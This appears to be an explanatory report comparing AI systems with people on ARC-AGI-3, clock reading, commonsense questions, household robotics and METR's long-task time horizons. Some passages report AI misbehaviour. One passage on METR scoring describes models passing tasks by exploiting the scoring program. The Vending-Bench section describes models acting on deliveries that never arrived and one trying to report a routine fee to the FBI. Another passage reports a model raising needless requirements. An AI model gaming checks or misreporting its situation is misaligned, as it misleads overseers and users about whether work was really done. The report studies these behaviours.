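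The headline goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% in the same Standard harness, so a change of harness can't explain the gain. Even with better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol kept scoring far below 100% on the easier public games. Astra is a much better player than its predecessor, and the Standard harness understates its ability.

An odd result in the table supports this reading. In the Standard harness, Astra does better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because it writes more of its working into its visible notes when private reasoning is off, and the Standard harness keeps those notes. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise, using a shorthand Astra had invented to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

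The Provider Adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparing models with people. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing their thoughts after every move. A model that fails only because it has lost its earlier reasoning may still be able to learn new rules. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it.

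Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses with game-specific strategies around three public games, then tried them on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to new games. But by ARC Prize's own description, the game with the 97.1% score was not one of the three the researchers had worked on, so the harness seems to have carried over to some new games but not others.

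ARC Prize also concludes from the 97.1% that perception was not what limited the models' scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that scores depend more on perception than on planning. People see a picture, whereas models in the official test receive the grid as text and have to reconstruct the shapes from it. The Duke result shows that models can do this in some games, but perception could still be an obstacle in the rest.

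### Training for the format

Developers can train models for ARC puzzles even though every puzzle has a new rule. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After enough rounds, a new puzzle may closely resemble one from training. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either deliberately or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

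This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, though it doesn't show how much this raised its score. So ARC-AGI-2 scores are weaker evidence than they seem that models can now handle unfamiliar problems in general. The human testers had no comparable practice.

ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games and designed the private ones to use mostly different mechanics. It also excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard, and showed why by releasing a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. But a developer could still train a model on many home-made games in the same style. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not address whether OpenAI did this, so Astra's result may reflect a general ability to learn new games, a lot of practice with similar ones, or both.

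### The price of a game

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. By that measure a person was about 20 times cheaper, even though the payment covered their time and willingness to turn up as well as their thinking. ARC Prize also estimates, less seriously, that the energy a human brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

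The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves, so it leaves out cost, which matters when comparing AI with people. With maximum reasoning in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient even on games that an AI could solve. But a model can think for as long as its budget allows before each move without lowering its score, while people had about 20 minutes per game. Astra learned from fewer interactions with the game than people did, but it was much less cost-efficient.

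### How far the results reach

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and a "step-function change", but does not claim that the model has human-level general intelligence, because the games are narrow. They have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC Prize also intends to keep making new tests as models improve. Its *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". When humans lead on a new ARC test, it is therefore partly because the test was designed that way. Such a lead shows that models still have weak spots, but not how common they are.

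The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. It argues that models, unlike humans, reason well only in subjects they know enough about and where their answers can be checked automatically during training, which would make their weak spots predictable. The games in the paper seemed to fit this argument when the paper appeared in the spring, but within about five months Astra was playing them more efficiently than most people. Astra's success counts against the argument unless OpenAI trained it on similar games, which would have been possible because a program can check whether a player has won.

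The latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but has not improved at everything else. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that the model interrupts long tasks with strange questions and repeats steps in loops. These complaints are anecdotal, but the model also scored 53 on an index of coding tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra.

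## Perception, common sense and physical skill

AI systems have struggled with reading a clock, running an errand and folding laundry. Unlike the ARC puzzles, which are unfamiliar to everyone who takes them, these tasks are so familiar that people hardly think of them as skills. Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988 and offered an evolutionary explanation. His explanation fits the evidence from household robots fairly well but fits language and much of computer vision badly.

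### Moravec's argument

Moravec based his argument on how long ago different human abilities evolved. Animals have had to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. People have inherited a great deal of brain machinery for perception and movement as a result. This machinery works without conscious effort, so people mistake its tasks for easy ones. Moravec estimated that abstract reasoning is less than 100,000 years old. Evolution has had little time to refine it, so people find it hard even where it takes little computation. A computer inherits neither ability, so crossing a cluttered room should take it far more computation than algebra.

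Language is an awkward case for this argument. Speaking feels effortless, and for decades many researchers counted fluent conversation among the hardest goals in AI. But language is newer than vision, which suggests it should be relatively easy for machines. Frontier models now write fluently, so how effortless a skill feels is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Age is a better guide here, but the billions of pages of text on the internet that models can learn from could also explain their fluency.

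Vision is an evolutionarily old ability, but machines now do much of it well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the best systems match or exceed the human baseline on ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% on college-level questions that combine text with diagrams and charts, against 88.6% for the best human expert. The remaining failures are specific rather than general, and the best-documented one is in reading clocks.

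### Reading clocks

Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, in September 2025. He drew 36 clock faces, some with Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colourful backgrounds, and made five clocks from each. Each of the 180 clocks comes with four questions. One is whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, what it is. The others involve adding or subtracting time, turning a hand by some angle, and converting to another time zone. Safar keeps most of the clocks private so that developers can't train on them.

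At launch, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The models also made much larger errors, with a median of one hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest, compared with three minutes for people. Random guessing would also produce a median error of three hours, because errors on a 12-hour dial range from zero to six hours.

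Models that read the time correctly almost always got the arithmetic questions right too, so the problem is reading the clock rather than reasoning about time.

By March 2026, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Stanford HAI reports its score as 50.1% in the report's highlights and 50.6% in the main text. The higher figure is probably right, since 91 of 180 clocks is 50.6% and no whole number of clocks gives 50.1%. The report also gives two scores for people, 90.1% and 90.7%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) puts the best model score at 66.7% a year after the launch. At that score, people would still lead by more than 20 points, but models would have closed most of the original gap.

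The trend is slightly less steep than it looks from these numbers, because the testing or scoring seems to have changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 13.3% at launch to 18.9% on a later leaderboard, and GPT-5's rose from 8.4% to 11.1%. The human baseline also comes from only five people, and the test's clock faces are stranger than those on most wall clocks.

Skill at reading clocks varies widely even among leading models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 topped a popular leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, but it read only 8.9% of test clocks correctly. Extra reasoning can accompany worse results. On the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while a version that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%. One hypothesis on that page is that the task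 requires reasoning about the image itself rather than a verbal description of it, in which case a model that misjudges where a hand points would not find the error by thinking longer about that description. However, reasoning does not always hurt, since GPT-5.4 took the lead at a high reasoning setting.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to training data. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 experiment in which models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or distorted dials. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging where they pointed. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty has less to do with data than with how models combine visual cues. The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because training on a large and varied collection of images might produce different results.

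Training data affects how AI draws clocks. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked image generators for three clocks without specifying a time, and in 67% of the images all three showed 10:10. When the prompt gave three other times in digits, 20 current models got all of them right in only 34% of images. Adding a drawing of a reference dial raised this to 75%. The models could often place the hands correctly, but a written request was usually not enough to overcome the bias toward 10:10.

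Clock reading is an odd test of Moravec's argument, since people didn't evolve to do it and children have to learn it. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues tested something closer to what he had in mind. They hid shapes and words in videos whose individual frames look like random noise, so that the pattern appears only through change over time. People recognized more than 98% of the patterns, and the models recognized none. But many video systems give the model only a sample of the frames, which may not preserve the pattern. If that happened here, the models would have failed because of missing input rather than an inability to understand motion.

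### The car-wash question

In a February 2026 social media post, a user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

Four answers in a viral post could be a fluke, so the company Opper AI asked 53 models the same question. When it asked each model once, 42 said to walk. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

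The models' answers do not read as if they had assumed that the car was already at the car wash, or that the person only wanted to book an appointment. A charitable listener might assume either, since anyone who realizes that the car has to come along has little reason to ask, and the question could be called ambiguous for that reason. But *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that praise walking as the efficient choice, and one of these replies gives trouble with walking as the only reason to drive.

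Small changes to the prompt can make the problem disappear or come back. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) had a model write down the situation and the task before answering, and it passed 17 of 20 trials. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and in terms of the person in the three it failed. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with these instructions alone. When the instructions were placed inside longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it passed none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. The model had the relevant knowledge throughout, but the wording around the question affected whether it used that knowledge.

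### How much the distance counts

Li and colleagues looked at how a model weighs the short distance against the purpose of the trip. They used seven models whose internal probabilities are open to researchers and computed a score for each distance d:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. They varied d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood the need for the car would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, so its score would stay below zero however close the car wash was. What they found was closer to

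s(d, car wash) ≈ s(d, coffee) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative number. The purpose of the trip made driving more likely by about the same amount at every distance, but the models still leaned towards walking when the distance was short. The six models that got the original question wrong switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, apparently because its initial preference for walking was weak rather than because it reasoned differently. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score for walking was only 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 brought it to about −1.6, or odds of roughly five to one in favour of driving.

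Li and colleagues also changed either the distance or the goal in the question. Changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal when the new wording contradicted the old, but only 1.2 to 19 times when it was neutral. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the wording, they treat it only as a sign that distance mattered more, not as a measurement of how much more.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

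If a model has simply learned that driving is the safe recommendation, it will pass the car-wash question without having thought about the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions about everyday decisions. A small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They score a model by its selectivity:

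S = p(cautious action when required) − p(cautious action when not required)

A model that always drives gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that always walks. These are five of the eleven results:

| | Cautious action when required | Cautious action when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
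| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

DeepSeek's model did about as well as the people, and the nine other models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first on ordinary accuracy, but it often raised requirements that did not apply.

The models did worst on questions where something had to be physically present, such as the car at the car wash. When that requirement applied, they chose the right action 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said to drive in an average of 46% of their answers.

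The human scores overstate human ability because Li and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer. This addresses the objection that the questions are ambiguous, but it also removes questions on which people would have done badly. The raters' lead over most of the models is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions.

Paired questions also cast doubt on some of the fixes. Li and colleagues tested four models with three general prompts, including one that, much like Jo's, asks the model to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, and it was small. Jo's prompt might work partly by making models favour driving, which can't be detected with the original question.

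Claude Opus 4.6 gave the cautious answer almost every time it was needed, so not all 2026 models make the car-wash error. Li and colleagues used the versions available in July 2026 and included none from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations. A newer model may also pass the original question because so many people wrote about it online, so new questions of the same kind are a better test.

### Robots in the home

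Stanford HAI's report highlights that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", but the figure comes from tests of simulated robots. The tests were part of a 2025 competition on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of homes with 1,000 activities that people said in surveys they would like robots to help with. The best team completed 12.4% of the competition's tasks, and scored about 26% with partial credit.

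Partial progress can exceed task completion by this much because errors accumulate. If a robot had an independent 81% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it would finish the whole task only 12% of the time.

Stanford HAI contrasts this result with 89.4% on another test, RLBench, and describes the difference as a gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. The comparison shows how much harder long and varied tasks are. RLBench has 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations of each, whereas the household activities are long and require the robot to move around. Both tests are simulations, so the comparison does not show how robots perform in real homes.

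*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research organization Epoch AI, rated 14 tasks for real robots in February 2026. It based each rating on the best available robot that acts without human control.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture, cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connect cables inside a PC, insert small objects such as keys, water plants, clean a kitchen, take out the trash |
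| Validated in the lab | Sort packages, fold basic laundry, tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carry a person through a building, deliver food |
| Production deployment | Pick and place varied items, navigate underwater |

Robots had not performed any of the six household tasks outside the lab. In the most complete dishwasher demonstration, a robot loaded plates and glasses but not forks or knives. No robot had removed a full bag from an indoor bin and tied it shut.

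These ratings are judgments based partly on companies' own videos, which are often short, edited or sped up. Longer runs are more informative. One company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with 99.4% success, and its robots later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers. These results are strong evidence that robots can fold towels, but a household robot would also have to handle jeans, and another company reported 75% success with those.

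Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but that matters less because a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

Navigation is the clearest exception to Moravec's pattern. Moving around is as old as animal life, yet robots deliver food and inspect pipelines. By late 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week, though mostly in favourable weather and with remote staff available to take over. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter little in navigation. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. A task's tolerance for error may therefore predict a robot's success better than how long ago the skill evolved.

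### Model, body or data

Simulated robots have no worn motors or flat batteries, so failures in the simulated competition come mostly from the control software. One company ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for six months and reported that people had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations. Wherever the person then finished the job, the robot's body was capable of it, so the obstacle was the software. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) describes the humanoid industry as expanding production faster than it demonstrates autonomous work.

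Hardware still limits some tasks. The same company's robot has only one arm and can't close a trash bag. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and turning a key is much harder without sensors that measure force. Poor results on such tasks are weak evidence about the AI model's abilities.

Stanford HAI considers data the biggest constraint. Language models learn from existing text, but each piece of robot data has to be produced with a physical robot or a detailed simulation. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also predicts that the pace of progress will depend on high-quality training data.

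How much data is needed depends partly on the system, though. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing shoes, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time. People need far fewer demonstrations, but like the 17-year-old learning to drive, they start with years of practice.

Broad training could give robots a similar head start. The company Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes and tested it on tidying bedrooms in homes outside the training data. The model often failed on the first try, but it performed nearly as well as a model the company had trained on data from the test homes.

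## Long tasks: coherence, reliability and learning from experience

A model building a piece of software may take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with programmers, therefore tracks the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from about four minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026. But the best model on METR's chart would still fail about one in four of the tasks that take a person a morning. Models also lack the knowledge of a project that people build up over months.

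### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a financial program run 30 times as fast, one of the longer tasks, takes about eight hours.

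METR first times people on the tasks. Professionals with about five years of relevant experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Models then attempt each task several times, and a program scores the results.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, METR's original formula is

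log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's general ability and β reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero. At the 80% horizon the odds of success are four to one, which gives

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β)

because the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6. The formula gives it a 65% chance of completing an eight-hour task, 77% for a four-hour task and 35% for a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours.

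A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the calculation ignores how long the model takes.

A time horizon also doesn't show that the model is half as reliable as a person. On the two groups of tasks that take longer than about a minute, the human testers succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. METR uses the testers' times but doesn't compare their success rate with the model's, so a time horizon alone can't show whether people or models are better at tasks of a given length.

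### Results up to November 2026

METR's latest results appeared on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks to the set, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

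The original tasks give the longest record. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists many of the 50% horizons. The 80% figures for two of the models come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR revised its tasks during this period, so small differences between the rows mean little.

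| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 55 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The pace surprised even people who follow it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher recalls that in January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks.

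Forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time is four months or seven. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly ten times the 16 hours measured for Mythos Preview. Models would reach that length in the middle of 2027 if the doubling time is four months, or in the spring of 2028 if it is seven. Both dates assume that the trend holds for tasks much longer than those used to establish it.

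The newest figures are also much less certain than the older ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of about three and a half doublings, which would take more than a year at the recent pace. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as insisting that warnings about the noise in these estimates should be taken literally.

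The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so the best models failed few of them. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours on this task set unreliable.

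The lengths of the long tasks are also less certain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later set have no usable human timing, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. Cotra says this is more common for long tasks.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Because a program scores every task, a model can sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, and a quarter of those passes are cheats. The model's 50% horizon is above eight hours if evaluators accept the cheats, but below eight hours if they count them as failures, because its success rate falls to 45%. Neither choice is clearly right, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

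A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results more accurately. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the apparent leap between GPT-4 and o1 falls within this two-to-30-minute range. The later gains fall outside it, so they are better evidence that models can handle longer work.

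### From half the time to almost always

Few employers would be satisfied with work that fails half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simple way to estimate what a 50% horizon implies about higher success rates. Suppose that a model has the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then shrinks like a radioactive substance, halving with each additional half-life h:

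p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long has two such stretches to survive, so the chance falls to 25%. Solving for the length at which a model succeeds with probability q gives

t_q = h × log₂(1/q)

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

The next table applies this to a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last column instead uses the type of curve METR uses, with β set to 0.585 so that the curve passes through the two figures for Mythos Preview.

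| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 h | 59 h |
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min |

On either assumption, a model that succeeds half the time at tasks involving two days' work is almost fully reliable only on tasks involving a few minutes' work. The 99% figures are extrapolations and could be well off. A 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred tasks, so a single task with a faulty scoring program could change the result.

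Ord's model predicts that an AI's 80% horizon will be 0.32 of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was close to this, at 0.36, but Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was generally about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The ratio is at most 0.19 for Mythos Preview and only 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so it had improved mainly on long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones.

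One likely explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. Suppose a model has a half-life of 50 hours on one kind of task and five hours on another, and each kind makes up half of all tasks. Its overall 50% horizon is then 13 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 3.2 hours, a quarter of that, because it fails many of the harder tasks early on. A jagged profile would therefore produce the low ratios even if the model failed at a constant rate within each kind of task.

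If a model's errors made further errors more likely, it would do comparatively well on short tasks, and its 80% horizon would be more than 0.32 of its 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier mistakes did raise the rate of later ones in models that answer without reasoning first. With its reasoning mode on, Alibaba's model Qwen3 was still about as accurate after 100 turns. The low ratios for recent models suggest that errors leading to more errors are not their main problem on METR's tasks, though larger differences between tasks could be masking the effect.

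Unreliability matters less when failures are easy to detect. If a program can check the result, a model that succeeds half the time can try again, and at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Without a reliable check, extra attempts help much less, because someone still has to pick out the good one.

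### Criticisms of the METR chart

The chart of time horizons is one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress, and two critics think people read far too much into it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

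METR concedes much of the first complaint, and Witkin takes his list of differences from METR's paper. A program scores every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of judgment. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with others, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Most don't require vision, because Kwa and colleagues chose mainly text-based tasks that suited the models of the time. The chart therefore provides little evidence about AI's weaknesses at reading clocks or handling objects.

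Kwa and colleagues tested whether realism affects their results by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The trend also held on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems, where the doubling time was even shorter. These findings are reasonable evidence that the trend applies to realistic software work, but weaker evidence for other work, since even the messiest tasks had to have a result that a program could score.

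The complaint about the sample matters less than Witkin suggests. If the testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would push back the dates they forecast by only a few years. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious because it would also distort the trend. That is a real possibility now that so many of the long tasks rely on estimates.

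In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responds to the excitement over Mythos Preview. He objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. The chart also covers only software, and the gains may come partly from tools such as code interpreters and from better harnesses rather than from larger models.

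He is right that the 50% figure is a poor guide to reliability, as the 80% horizon of about three hours shows. But METR also publishes the 80% horizon, and it has been rising at a similar rate, so reliability has improved, though from a much lower level. METR has moved towards its critics on the scope of the chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version of the original paper with a narrower title, and in January 2026 METR published a note in which Thomas Kwa explains the limitations and answers common misreadings.

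An employer who wants to know what an AI system can do has no reason to ignore its tools, just as nobody would test a programmer without a computer. But Marcus's point about tools does bear on whether training larger models would be enough to continue the trend, which the chart can't show. Kwa and colleagues themselves list better use of tools among the causes of the improvement, along with better reasoning and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes.

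The chart's hardest problem may be its use of a single scale. Ord observes that people can quickly do some simple spatial tasks that models cannot do, while models quickly do some things that would take people extremely long. In such cases, human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues also found that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, so a model has many time horizons. The chart shows the one for self-contained software tasks, and it is good evidence of rapid progress in that area. In its November update, METR tried to look beyond that area with tasks such as designing new AI evaluations, on which models did badly.

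### When people and models have more time or money

Other tests compare people and models directly as both get more time. RE-Bench has seven open-ended research engineering tasks that each take an expert about eight hours. Agents running on 2024 models led the experts at two hours per task but trailed them at 32, so the experts gained more from additional time. The 32 hours were a total across several separate attempts, so the result does not show how either side would do on one continuous project of that length. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the point at which experts overtake agents has probably moved, and these figures do not show that experts still lead.

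METR's newer "expenditure horizon" applies the same idea to money. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement, and the agent is the better buy only below that amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps over about two years.

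METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. METR puts the cost of that work at roughly $2,500, at $150 an hour. Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs.

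The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have bought an improvement of about 4%. The contest's maintainer thought that around 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

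METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and it may overstate how well the volunteers do. If improvements get harder to find as the record falls, the next 1% would cost more than the previous ones did on average. People who join such a contest may also be unusually good at it. Still, the result resembles RE-Bench's, even though the models tested were about two years newer. The agents made cheap early gains and then got less from further spending than people did. The newest models in the trial did clearly better than the older ones, and models released since could do better still.

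### Runs that derail

A model that can do every part of a job may still lose track of what it is doing over weeks of simulated time. The company Andon Labs released Vending-Bench in early 2025 to test for this. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, which requires it to order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each step is easy, but a full run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

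The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods. The only person who tried the simulation ended with $844 after five hours. But every model had some runs that went wrong, and Claude's worst of five finished below the $500 it started with. Typically, a model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, or lost track of an order, and then rarely recovered. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

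These breakdowns did not cluster around when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them. The human comparison is a single run by one person, which can't show how often people would fail, although probably few would call the FBI over $2. On this evidence, the models of early 2025 performed better than the person on average but were less dependable.

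Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It simulates a full year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge or mislead the model. The leading model at launch, Gemini 3 Pro, ended with about $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, which suggests that a model can stay coherent for a year and still run the business much less well than it could be run. The $63,000 figure is a calculation, and without scores from people, the second version has no human baseline.

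### Learning on the job

People get faster at a job as they learn it, and METR's timings leave out most of that improvement. Its testers were skilled but new to each task, like contractors on their first day. Kwa and colleagues also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software on a small number of real changes to the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take someone who knows the project between 53 minutes and a little over three hours.

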